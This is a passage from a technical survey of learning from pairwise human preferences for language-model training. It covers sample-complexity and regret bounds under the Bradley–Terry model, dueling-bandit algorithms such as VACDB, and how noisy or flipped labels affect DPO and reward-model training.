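apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. The seventh power builds up in steps. With T comparisons in a stage, the chance of failing to move up is at most about R_max × √(d/T). Over R_max stages these chances add up to R_max² × √(d/T), and a failure can cost up to R_max in reward. Keeping the expected loss below ε therefore requires T to grow as d × R_max⁶/ε², and there are R_max such stages.

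For a range of 4.6, where the best answer beats the worst 99% of the time, R_max⁷ is about 43,000, compared with 96 million for e^(4R_max). Neither is a realistic count of judgements, since both leave out other factors. Doubling the range still multiplies the seventh-power bound by 128.

The proof assumes that p is itself a weighted sum of d known features of the pair. This fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry model, in which p is an S-shaped function of the reward difference. A weighted sum can reproduce any set of probabilities if every pair of answers has its own feature, but d is then the number of pairs, which is enormous for a language model. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity. Whether the exponential factor disappears then depends on how fast that measure grows with the reward range.

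#### The experiments

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three iterations, using another model as the judge. They compared SE-POPO with XPO, Xie and colleagues' method, and with DPO, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, XPO 73.0% and DPO 72.4%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that corrects for response length, SE-POPO reached 40.1%, XPO 38.2% and DPO 36.1%. These gains are modest, and three iterations on one reward scale cannot show how the number of judgements needed grows with the reward range.

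A separate experiment tested the explanation more directly. It used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the second answer in each comparison. The first answer always came from the latest model.

| Source of the second answer | Win rate over the initial model, iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Average reward, iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 86.95% | 91.24% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
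| Initial model | 86.83% | 89.44% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

(The paper prints the two rewards for iteration 3 the other way round. This looks like a slip, because the text describes the opposite pattern and a nearly identical DPO run elsewhere in the paper scores −0.02.)

By iteration 3 the win rates differ by less than two percentage points, while the average rewards differ by 2.6. The model trained against the initial model learned to beat it reliably, then improved slowly. This pattern fits the explanation of Chen and colleagues, and it suggests that win rate against a weak baseline can be a misleading measure of progress. But the experiment compares training against a fixed opponent with training against the latest model, and does not test SE-POPO's staged opponent. The second answers also differ in more than strength, because the latest model makes different kinds of mistakes for the judge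 to correct.

### Whether the exponential factor is avoidable

When there are only two options and their rewards differ by 10, estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 judgements. No unbiased method can do it with fewer, because Fisher information limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be.

Options of intermediate quality reduce the number of judgements needed. If there are options at every unit of reward between the two, the learner can measure ten differences of 1 and add them up. The errors add up too, but the total falls to about 2,000 judgements. Four steps of 2.5 need only about 900. The most efficient step is about 2.4, where the better option wins around 92% of the time. Near ties are the most informative comparisons for measuring a single difference, but covering the whole gap with them takes too many steps.

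The exponential also disappears when the task is to find a near-best option in a list of n. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both assumptions behind the knockout tournament of Falahatgar and colleagues. Near an even split, a win probability 0.01 above one half corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.04, so their result gives an option within ε of the best reward using a number of judgements proportional to n × log(1/error)/ε², however wide the range. A lower bound in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) is consistent with this. For pairs, each rival adds a term equal to a quarter of the variance of its comparison with the best option, divided by the squared gap between that comparison's win probability and one half. This term shrinks as the reward difference grows. When rivals are very weak, the number of judgements needed is still proportional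 to n, because every option has to be looked at.

Treating the options as a list of n items is little help for a language model, because n is practically infinite. Shared features could replace the list, but the number of questions needed may still grow exponentially with the number of features. Jun and colleagues prove a lower bound that looks discouraging. They construct a large set of items and an equally large set of possible reward functions, each of which makes one item almost certain to get a "yes" and the rest almost certain to get a "no". Asking about a wrong item reveals almost nothing about which one is right, so for some reward function the learner needs at least one question for every sixteen items. The number of items, and therefore the minimum number of questions, grows exponentially with the number of features.

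But in that construction the learner asks about one item at a time, in effect comparing it with a fixed reference, so the bound doesn't apply to a learner who can compare any two items. The bound reflects both the difficulty of searching a huge set and the flatness of the curve.

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) shows that the curve's flat ends can even help in the long run when a learner asks about single items and measures its losses in probability of success. This measure treats 99% and 99.5% as nearly equal, so it avoids converting probabilities into rewards, the step at which the flat ends cause difficulty. The flat ends mainly lengthen an early phase of learning, and in most reasonable cases only mildly.

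The evidence so far therefore suggests that the problem comes mostly from distant opponents. None of these works proves an exponential lower bound for a learner who chooses both options freely and has intermediate ones available. The bound of Chen and colleagues also leaves the question open for some reward functions, because it relies on an assumption about p.

Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a line of research that, like SE-POPO, avoids the exponential by targeting win rates. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* presents a procedure that draws both answers from the current model and favours optimistic reward estimates. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* improves on the guarantee of Wu and colleagues, whose method needs no bonus for trying uncertain answers, but its own guarantee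 still includes a factor of η × e^(2η).

That last exponential comes from how far training can move the model from the reference model. It doesn't come from a flat Bradley–Terry curve, because Wu and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, where the curve is never flat. A larger η means a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model, and training can change an answer's probability by a factor of up to e^η, which is about 148 at η = 5. The trained model can therefore end up favouring answers that the reference model rarely gives, and for which there are few judgements.

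Drawing both answers from the current model doesn't solve this problem. Xie and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, where the reference model almost never gives the better one. With a penalty strength of 0.01, DPO with fresh comparisons can run for more than 130,000 rounds and still, with a fixed positive probability, be far from the best model. This happens because people rarely get to compare the better answer with the worse one, not because their judgements are noisy.

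## Regret when the system acts while it learns

A company that asks its chatbot's users to choose between two answers is collecting judgements while serving customers. Every poor answer it shows in order to learn gives a customer worse service, so it faces a dueling bandit problem, in which the goal is to keep regret low.

### Two options

Suppose a learner has T rounds and only two options, A and B, of which A is better. A's shortfall in win probability is zero and B's is the gap, so each comparison of A with B adds the average of the two, half the gap, to the regret.

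The learner can compare A with B in every round, for a total regret of gap × T ÷ 2. Or it can compare them until it is confident, and then show the winner against itself, at no further cost if the winner is A. If it settles on B by mistake, it pays the gap in every remaining round, up to gap × T in all. It therefore needs an error rate of about 1/T, so that mistakes add no more than one gap on average. Settling the pair that reliably takes a number of judgements proportional to log T ÷ gap², and each costs an amount proportional to the gap. Leaving out constants,

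regret ≈ the smaller of gap × T and log T ÷ gap.

The table is for 10,000 rounds.

| Gap | gap × T | log T ÷ gap | Smaller of the two | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 23 | 23 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 92 | 92 | 21 |
| 0.03 | 300 | 307 | 300 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 921 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9,210 | 10 | 5 |

The last column gives the total regret if each comparison adds half the gap. The number of comparisons comes from the lower bound that Jain and colleagues cite for a learner that doesn't know the gap, with an error rate of one in 10,000. The figures are smaller, but the pattern is the same.

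A near tie takes many judgements to resolve, but choosing the worse option adds little regret. Settling a gap of 0.001 at this error rate would take more than four million judgements, while ignoring it for all 10,000 rounds adds at most 10 to the regret. When the gap is wide, each mistake adds more regret, but the learner finds the better option almost at once. Regret is highest for gaps that the learner can only just resolve in the time it has. The two formulas give the same regret, √(T × log T), when the gap is √(log T ÷ T). For a million rounds, the worst gap is about 0.004 and the regret about 3,700. Worst-case regret therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

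With more options, each rival adds its own term to the regret. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lists a method whose regret grows mainly with the sum of 1/gap over the rivals. The number of judgements needed to identify the best option by direct comparison depends on the sum of 1/gap², so close rivals dominate regret less than they dominate that number. If model A in the text-to-image data led model C by only 51–49, C would account for about 98% of the sum for judgements but 73% of the sum for regret.

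### Options with features

Di and colleagues study a harder version, in which each round can bring a new set of options, such as new answers to a new prompt. Each option has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A link function turns the difference in reward between two options into a preference probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, but their analysis allows others, as long as the slope stays between a positive lower bound κ and an upper bound L. Regret here is average regret, measured in reward.

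Earlier methods for this problem have regret of order d√T, and no method can do better in the worst case when there are very many options. Di and colleagues' method, VACDB, has a bound that they summarise as

d × √(sum of the variances of all judgements) + d.

With 5 features and 4,000 rounds, d√T is 316. If every judgement had a preference probability of 0.99, the variances would sum to about 40 and the new bound would be 36. Both formulas omit constants and logarithms, but the difference looks large.

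VACDB sorts its judgements into layers, each with its own estimate of the weights and half the tolerance of the previous layer. In each round it follows these steps.

1. Start in the first layer with all the options on offer.
2. Look for a pair whose uncertainty exceeds the layer's tolerance. Uncertainty is high when earlier comparisons say little about the features on which the two options differ. If there is such a pair, show it, store the judgement in this layer and end the round.
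3. If there is none, drop every option whose estimated reward trails the leader's by more than the margin of error, and move to the next layer with the rest.
4. If only one option remains, or the remaining ones have almost no uncertainty, show the pair with the highest total of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty.

Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of judgements a layer needs, as the inverse-square law would suggest.

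Within a layer, a judgement's weight is the tolerance divided by the pair's uncertainty. This prevents one comparison in a poorly explored direction from dominating the estimate. The weights don't depend on how noisy the pair is, but the margin of error in step 3 does. To calculate that margin, VACDB adds up the squared differences between people's answers, scored 1 or 0, and the probabilities its model predicted. If people nearly always answer as predicted, the sum is small, the margin narrows and weak options drop out sooner. In early layers the predictions are too rough for this, so VACDB assumes a variance of 1 for every judgement, four times the true maximum.

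The rule in step 4 is symmetric, meaning it treats both options alike. ColSTIM instead picks a favourite and then the strongest challenger, while MaxInP picks the most uncertain pair among the options that could still be best. Di and colleagues show that the loss in one round is at most a constant times the pair's uncertainty bonus. The bounds differ only in that constant, which is 1 under the symmetric rule, 1.5 under a favourite-and-challenger rule and 2 under MaxInP's rule.

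### Whether clear comparisons cost only order d

Di and colleagues conclude that if comparisons are deterministic, the variances vanish and regret is only of order d. That conclusion rests on the short form of the bound. The theorem in full is

regret ≤ (d ÷ κ) × √(sum of variances) + d × (L² ÷ κ² + 1 ÷ κ),

again without constants and logarithms. The short form treats κ and L as fixed numbers. For the logistic link, however, the slope is the variance p(1 − p), as *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) also notes, so when variance falls towards zero, κ does too.

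The theorem then implies the opposite of what the short form suggests. Since κ is the smallest possible slope, no judgement has a variance below κ, and the variances of T judgements add up to at least κT. The first term is therefore at least d√(T ÷ κ), which is at least 2d√T because κ is at most 1/4.

The table shows the case most favourable to the bound, where every judgement has the same p and no pair of options is further apart. It again uses 5 features and 4,000 rounds.

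| p of every judgement | Variance, and κ | Short form | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 160 | 670 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 150 | 720 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 100 | 1,150 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 36 | 6,900 |

As judgements become more consistent, the short form falls while the full bound rises. The proof depends only on the variances from rounds in which VACDB explores, so the first term can be smaller than the table implies. This does not reduce the second term, which at p = 0.99 is about 740 per feature, compared with 1 in the short form.

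The theorem does not cover strictly deterministic comparisons. It requires a smooth link function with a slope of at least κ, but when comparisons are deterministic, the preference probability p jumps from 0 to 1 as the reward difference crosses zero and is flat everywhere else. Another link function would not help, because if p is already close to 1 for small reward differences, it can barely rise any further, so κ must be tiny.

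A high upper bound doesn't mean that regret is high, and the two-option case suggests that it isn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a known gap, Wald's test at an error of 1/T stops at a lead of about log T divided by the reward difference. This takes log T ÷ (2 × gap × reward difference) comparisons on average, and each costs half the reward difference. Multiplying the two gives

regret ≈ log T ÷ (4 × gap),

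in which the reward difference has cancelled out. For a near-deterministic pair and 10,000 rounds, the result is about 5. Rounding up to whole comparisons adds roughly half the reward difference at most. With many features, the noise-free search described in the previous section also needs a number of questions close to proportional to d, if the learner can construct its own options. The claim of order d may therefore be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

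The theorem improves on earlier results within a single problem, since those also have a factor of 1/κ. If the pairs VACDB explores have an average variance of 0.09 instead of 0.25, the first term of its regret bound is 40% lower. But the theorem doesn't show that regret is lower in problems with large reward differences than in problems with small ones.

### The simulation

Di and colleagues tested VACDB with simulated judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The 32 options were all the combinations of five features that each equal +1 or −1. The true weights formed a random vector of length 1, and each run lasted 4,000 rounds. Over 128 runs, VACDB had lower average regret than MaxInP, ColSTIM and a simpler method that uses the symmetric choice without layers. They tuned the margin of error separately for each method.

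To test the effect of variance, Di and colleagues then multiplied the weights by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Larger weights make the judges more consistent, and VACDB's regret fell as the weights grew. They attribute this drop to the variance term in their theorem.

The experiment can't separate the effect of variance from the effect of the gap. If the five weights are equal in size, the best option beats its closest rival 61% of the time at a factor of 0.5 and 97% at a factor of 4. The variance falls ninefold, but the squared gap grows more than eighteenfold. The problem would therefore also be easier for a method that ignores variance, and the experiment includes no such method for comparison.

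The paper defines regret with the true weights, which in this experiment should mean the multiplied ones, but it doesn't state whether the reported regret figures use them. If they do, the same mistake adds eight times as much regret at a factor of 4 as at 0.5, so total regret can have fallen only if mistakes became far rarer or milder. If the figures use the original weights, the same curves are weaker evidence. The factors 2 and 4 also make the weights longer than the theorem allows. Applying the factor to the features instead of the weights fixes this, but κ shrinks either way.

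With equal weights, 1/κ rises from about 11 at a factor of 0.5 to about 59 million at a factor of 4. Regret fell over the same range, though it would have risen sharply if it depended on 1/κ. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the dependence on 1/κ comes from the proof than that VACDB benefits from estimating variance.

The paper's formula gives a further reason to doubt the second point. Under it, VACDB starts using estimated variances only when 2 to the power of the layer number exceeds 64 times a factor greater than 1. That can't happen before the seventh layer, and Di and colleagues report that four layers were enough in this experiment. VACDB would then never have used the variance estimate, and its advantage would come from its layers and eliminations. Their tuning may have changed this threshold, but the paper doesn't mention such a change.

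They also used judgements from crowd workers on which of two historical events came first, for 100 events. The data contain no features, so they estimated both features and weights from the judgements and used the fitted model to simulate new judgements. VACDB overtook MaxInP after about 2,500 rounds. Since the simulated judgements followed the model exactly, the experiment doesn't show how VACDB performs with people who depart from it.

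### Removing the slope from the main term

Researchers had already met the same factor in logistic bandits, where the learner shows one option at a time and gets a yes or a no. Bounds there used to grow as d√T ÷ κ. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) presents one algorithm with a bound of d√(T ÷ κ) and another with a bound of

d√T + d² ÷ κ,

up to logarithms. (The paper defines κ the other way up, as one divided by the smallest slope.) In the second bound, the flat ends of the curve add an amount that hardly grows with the number of rounds. It can still be large. Abeille and colleagues point out that this bound becomes useful only after about 1/κ² rounds. If some option gets a yes 99% of the time, that is about 10,000 rounds, and at 99.9% it is about a million. They also cite sets of options for which, when κ is small enough compared with 1/T, no method can keep regret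 from growing in proportion to T.

Di, He and Gu brought this idea to dueling bandits with features. They mainly study adversaries who flip labels, but their results also cover the case without an adversary. For general link functions, they prove that no method can avoid regret of order d√T ÷ κ. Their proof uses a link whose slope is κ everywhere, even at an even split, so every judgement is only weakly related to reward. The logistic link always has a slope of 1/4 at an even split, however flat it is further out. For this link, they give an algorithm that estimates the slope separately for each pair it shows, which removes κ from the part of the regret bound that grows with √T.

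*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of why this works. If average regret in a round is small, both options are nearly as good as the best one, so they are nearly tied with each other. Near ties reveal the most about reward differences. A learner that keeps regret low therefore ends up in the steep part of the curve automatically, and spends only a limited number of rounds at the flat ends.

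This argument requires both options to be good. If regret counts only the better of the two, a learner can pair the best option with a poor one forever without adding any regret, and learn very little from the answers.

A variance-aware bound helps less once the learner shows mostly near-best options, because each judgement then has a variance close to 1/4 and d × √(sum of variances) grows like d√T/2. Low variance helps in the long run mainly when the best option is far enough ahead for the learner to stop exploring before only near ties are left.

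The algorithm of Zhang, Li and colleagues chooses its two options by different rules. The first is the favourite under the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the second, the algorithm considers every reward function that fits past judgements almost as well as that estimate. It picks the option with the highest estimated reward plus twice the amount by which the favourite's lead over that option could shrink under one of those functions. The algorithm works for rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, but it is slow because each round requires refitting the model and searching through all the plausible reward functions.

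The table gives bounds for the logistic link, with rewards that are weighted sums of features and lie between −B and B. VACDB's bound assumes weights of length at most 1.

| Method | Main term | Term that hardly grows with T |
|---|---|---|
| VACDB | (d ÷ κ) × √(sum of variances) | d ÷ κ² |
| Di, He and Gu | d × B^1.5 × √T | d² × B² ÷ κ² |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | d × √(B × T) | d² × B² ÷ κ² |

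The term in the last column can exceed the main term for a very long time. Suppose there are five features and the rewards range widely enough that the best option beats the worst 99% of the time, so that B is about 2.3. In the bound of Zhang, Li and colleagues, the main term then overtakes the other only after about 30 billion rounds. A real learner may do far better than its bound, but for any realistic number of users these guarantees haven't removed the problem of the flat curve.

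Some systems are judged only on the option they finally recommend, not on the options they show while learning. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) studies this case for logistic bandits and finds that the usual lower-bound argument no longer applies. That argument relies on the learner showing near-best options in most rounds, which it must do to keep total regret low. When only the final recommendation counts, the learner can show whichever options are most informative.

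### Neural networks and the weighting of noisy judgements

Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, replace the weighted sum of known features with a neural network that learns its own features. Unlike VACDB, their method weights each judgement by one divided by its estimated variance, up to a cap. They describe this as a filter that gives less weight to uncertain judgements on close pairs.

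This weighting looks backwards for learning reward differences. Oh and colleagues note that the variance equals the Fisher information in the Bradley–Terry model, so their method gives the least weight to the most informative judgements. Inverse-variance weighting suits averaging measurements that all respond equally strongly to the unknown quantity. Near-deterministic judgements have little noise, but they barely respond to a change in reward.

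For example, suppose all pairs in a dataset differ by one unit of a feature whose weight is unknown, and other known differences make half of the pairs 50–50 and the other half 99–1. With plenty of data, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights every judgement equally, gives the most precise estimate. Weighting judgements by inverse variance requires almost seven times as many for the same precision. By contrast, when the algorithm of Di, He and Gu calculates its uncertainty, it gives a comparison more weight when the estimated slope, and therefore the variance, is higher.

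The bound that Oh and colleagues prove is

d × √(sum of variances) + √(d × T).

The second term remains even when the variance is zero. The paper attributes it to errors in the features the network learns, which a method with known features doesn't make. Low variance can therefore improve the bound from d√T to √(dT) at best, which is a factor of about 2.2 for five features and 10 for a hundred.

The analysis limits rewards to between −1 and 1. With a logistic link, no option can then beat another more than 88% of the time, and the variance of a comparison is never below 0.105. The first term of the regret bound can therefore be at most about a third smaller than it would be if every comparison were an even split. The proof also needs a network whose width grows as T⁶, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 10²⁴ units per layer, before constants. The experiments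 of that length used networks 100 to 1,000 units wide, so the proof doesn't explain why the method performed well.

In simulations with five features, five options and rewards that aren't weighted sums of the features, the neural method had lower regret than VACDB, as expected when VACDB's model of rewards is wrong. The more relevant experiment compares two versions of the neural method, identical except for their weights, on a dataset where the better option always wins. After 200 rounds, regret was 0.017 with variance weights and 0.199 with equal weights.

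This is the clearest experimental evidence that accounting for variance can help when judgements are deterministic, but it is probably weak evidence about mixed data. When no answer is wrong, heavy weights have no noise to amplify, and they make the learner confident sooner, so it stops exploring earlier. In a dataset with both clear pairs and near ties, the same weights would let the rare surprising answers on clear pairs destabilise the estimate. Oh and colleagues' cap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

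### Measuring regret in win probability

Much of the difficulty with flat curves comes from measuring regret in reward. If regret is measured in win probability instead, choosing the second-best option adds almost no regret when both it and the best option beat the alternatives nearly every time.

A bound on reward regret is easy to convert into a bound on probability regret. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so an option whose reward is one unit below the best loses to it with a probability of at most 0.75. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* uses this fact to make the conversion. Converting in the other direction requires dividing by the smallest slope, which reintroduces the factor 1/κ.

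κ can remain in the analysis even when regret is measured differently. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures regret as the gap between how often the best model and the current model would beat a chosen opponent. Its algorithm still estimates reward differences, and the theoretical margin of error for those estimates is proportional to 1/κ. If the largest reward difference corresponds to a 99–1 split, the margin is about 25 times as wide as it would be if κ were the slope at an even split. In practice, the algorithm replaces this margin with one based on the typical uncertainty of recent comparisons.

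Wu and colleagues also change the goal, which makes regret grow much more slowly. They measure performance with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and show that regret over T rounds then grows as log T instead of √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten and log T by 1.5. With the penalty, the ideal model is a mixture of answers, and a small error in the estimated preferences shifts the mixture only slightly. The loss is proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t rounds, and adding up 1/t over all the rounds gives log T.

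The result holds even for preferences that don't fit any reward function, though it includes the factor e^η for how far training can move the model. It also counts regret only for the current model's answer, and not for the second answer in each comparison, which comes from the reference model. This suits a company that pays annotators to read both answers. If real users see both, the reference model's weaker answers add regret in every round, and total regret grows in proportion to T.

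## What wrong labels cost when language models are trained

Datasets for training chatbots often have only one label per pair, so mistakes can't be corrected by majority vote. The wrong labels go into training, and the errors have to average out across many pairs. The number of extra labels needed depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs the errors affect.

### Flips that affect every pair equally

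Suppose that errors reverse each label with probability f, whatever the pair. A recorded vote for A is then either a true vote for A that survived or a vote for B that errors reversed:

recorded p = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

recorded p − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2).

Every gap is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2f. Because the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)².

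| Flip rate f | Share of the gap that remains | Labels needed, relative to none flipped | Largest reward difference that ordinary training learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 0.41 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 0.20 |

At a flip rate of 40%, 100,000 labels are worth about as much as 4,000 clean ones. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for language models. It corrects the loss of DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, for a known flip rate f. The bound on how far the corrected method falls short in reward grows as 1/(1 − 2f), so keeping the bound the same takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as it would with clean ones.

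The rule is accurate for near ties but underestimates the number of labels needed for clear pairs, where flips also add variance. At a flip rate of 30%, a 99–1 pair looks like a 70–30 pair. A majority vote on it then needs 17 labels instead of one, and measuring the reward difference takes about 130 times as many labels.

The last column of the table shows another effect, which more data doesn't remove. *ROPO* (2024) proves that ordinary DPO, trained on flipped labels, converges to the recorded probabilities, not the true ones. Since the recorded p never exceeds 1 − f, no learned reward difference can exceed log((1 − f)/f). The learned differences are too small but keep their signs, so the order of the answers doesn't change.

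*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) observed both effects by swapping labels in a public dataset of human preferences. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward difference fell much faster, halving at a swap rate of 16% for one model and 33% for another. Checking a reward model's accuracy would therefore miss most of the damage from a moderate number of wrong labels. According to the formula above, the average reward difference should halve at a swap rate of 25% for near ties and 8% for 99–1 pairs. Only the first model is within that range, so the formula is only a rough guide to finite training.

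### Errors that fall on near ties

Under the Bradley–Terry model, most wrong labels fall on near ties, where choosing the worse answer costs little.

In a dataset where half the pairs have a reward difference of 0.2 and half have a difference of 4, Bradley–Terry judges get 23.4% of the labels wrong. The table compares these judges with perfect judges whose labels are randomly flipped at the same rate.

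| | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, Bradley–Terry | 45% | 1.8% |
| Wrong labels, random flips | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Average reward lost by following one label, Bradley–Terry | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Average reward lost by following one label, random flips | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Labels to settle the pair with 5% error, Bradley–Terry | about 270 | 1 |
| Labels to settle the pair with 5% error, random flips | 9 | 9 |

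Averaged over the two halves, following a single label loses 0.08 units of reward under Bradley–Terry noise and 0.49 under random flips, about six times as much. The average loss for a pair of answers is their reward difference multiplied by the chance that the label is wrong. Under Bradley–Terry noise this product never exceeds 0.28, however far apart the answers are, while under random flips it grows in proportion to the difference.

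If the goal is to put every pair in the right order, the comparison reverses and Bradley–Terry noise is far worse, because each near tie takes hundreds of labels. The harm from errors therefore depends on more than the flip rate. Training a chatbot is closer to the first goal, since users lose little when it gives the slightly worse of two answers.

### Reward grows very slowly with the number of labels

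Aouad and colleagues measured how much reward can be achieved with a given number of comparisons, with and without Bradley–Terry noise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judge, and its scores were treated as the true quality of each answer. The experiment had four steps.

1. A small chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena. The researchers split the answers to each prompt into 300 pairs.
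2. The 70B model labelled the pairs. In the noiseless version, the answer with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, the winner was drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.
3. Much smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.
4. On 128 new prompts, each small model picked its favourite among N answers, and the 70B model scored the choice. The result for each reward model is its peak, the highest average score at any N up to 8,192. A larger N allows better choices but also makes it easier to exploit the small model's mistakes.

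The peak reward grew like √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Without noise, this curve fitted nearly perfectly, while a curve proportional to √M explained only 80% of the variation for the 0.6B model. The experiment tested noisy labels only on the two smaller models, where √log M explained 95% to 96% of the variation. For the 0.6B model with noisy labels, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Growth is therefore clearly slow with noisy labels too, but its exact form is less certain.

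Each curve also had its own starting level and slope, so a good fit shows only that reward follows the same kind of curve with and without noise. Noise could still reduce the reward.

#### Why noise changes the constant and not the form

The theory treats rewards as normally distributed, so the best of m random answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and any answer that nobody has compared has an expected reward equal to the average. So even if every label is correct, no method can gain more than it would by choosing the best of 2M answers.

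Aouad and colleagues show that noisy labels can come close to this ceiling by choosing √(2M) answers and comparing every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, that means 774 answers, each compared with 773 others. An answer's score is its share of wins. Random errors largely average out in this score, leaving a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points, so the highest-scoring answer is close to the best of the 774. Because the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, the gain is roughly 70% of the ceiling or more when M is large. With fewer comparisons, noise lowers the share of the ceiling that the theorem guarantees.

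Random flips would shrink all differences in win share by the same factor, 1 − 2f, so the law would probably keep the same form with them too.

The experiment is less favourable than this construction because each answer appeared in only one comparison, so labelling errors could not average out for any single answer. The reward model had to learn from similar answers instead, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

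#### What extra labels buy under this law

At a flip rate of 30%, making up for random flips takes 6.25 times as many labels, for example 62,500 instead of 10,000. With that increase, the square root of log M, where M is the number of labels, rises only about 9.5%, from 3.03 to 3.32. Leaving the noise in therefore lowers reward only slightly.

The percentage depends on how much labels for one prompt help with another. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a typical prompt, the theoretical ceiling rises by 16% instead. The calculation also assumes that someone tunes the amount of optimisation to the quality of the reward model, as in the experiment, which used each model's peak as its result.

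### Steep losses at high noise rates

Gao and colleagues had earlier found a much stronger effect in a different kind of experiment. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing conversations. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, which they then corrupted in one of three ways:

- random flips, with the same probability for every pair;
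- Bradley–Terry noise, with all reward differences divided by an adjustable "temperature";
- normally distributed errors added to each answer's reward before the comparison.

The win rate here is how often the trained model's answer scored higher than one from the model before preference training. Each additional 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, where the trained model won more than half the time. With completely random labels, the trained model did worse than the original.

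The fall can accelerate without a threshold at which learning breaks down. Suppose clean labels produce a model that wins 98% of the time, and a flip rate of f multiplies its reward advantage by 1 − 2f. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its win rate is 91% at a flip rate of 20%, 83% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The decline is slow at first because a model that nearly always wins can lose much of its advantage and still win most of the time. The observed fall above 40% is steeper than in this example, possibly because the remaining signal is also harder to learn from a fixed number of labels.

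This helps reconcile the two studies. Aouad and colleagues measured reward and chose the best amount of optimisation for each reward model. Gao and colleagues measured a win rate under mostly fixed training settings, so shrunken rewards led directly to less improvement. In their experiments, strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help and sometimes hurt, which makes sense if noise had already made the rewards too small to move the model far.

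#### Why the three types of noise did similar harm

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at equal rates. This seems to conflict with the view that errors on near ties do less harm, but the temperature settings may explain the discrepancy.

For summaries, producing a noise rate of 20% required a temperature of 0.9, close to ordinary Bradley–Terry. At that temperature, a pair with a reward difference of 4 got a wrong label only about 1% of the time, so the errors were concentrated on near ties. A noise rate of 45% required a temperature of 8, at which the same pair got a wrong label 38% of the time, almost as often as a near tie. Bradley–Terry noise at high rates is therefore much like flipping labels at random.

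The types of noise differ most at low noise rates, where none lowered the win rate much. With five to ten runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a small difference between them. It is good evidence that the type of noise matters little at high noise rates, but weaker evidence that it never matters.

### Losses that allow for flips

Several training methods change the loss so that flipped labels do less damage, but not all of them recover the size of a reward difference.

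#### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the average effect of the flips. Their loss, called rDPO, is

((1 − f) × loss for the label as recorded − f × loss for the opposite label) ÷ (1 − 2f).

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. At f = 40%, it is three times the loss on the recorded label minus twice the loss on the opposite label. If 70% of people prefer A, flips reduce A's recorded share to 54%, and ordinary training would lead the model to predict 54%. The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, is lowest when the model predicts 70%.

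The correction removes the bias but still requires extra labels, because it makes each label's effect much larger, whether the label is right or wrong. In one test, researchers trained a model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges and flipping 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO ended with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while rDPO scored 0.99, as good as training on clean labels, after only 3,200 labels. By the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule, those were equivalent to about 128 clean labels, so the task must have been easy.

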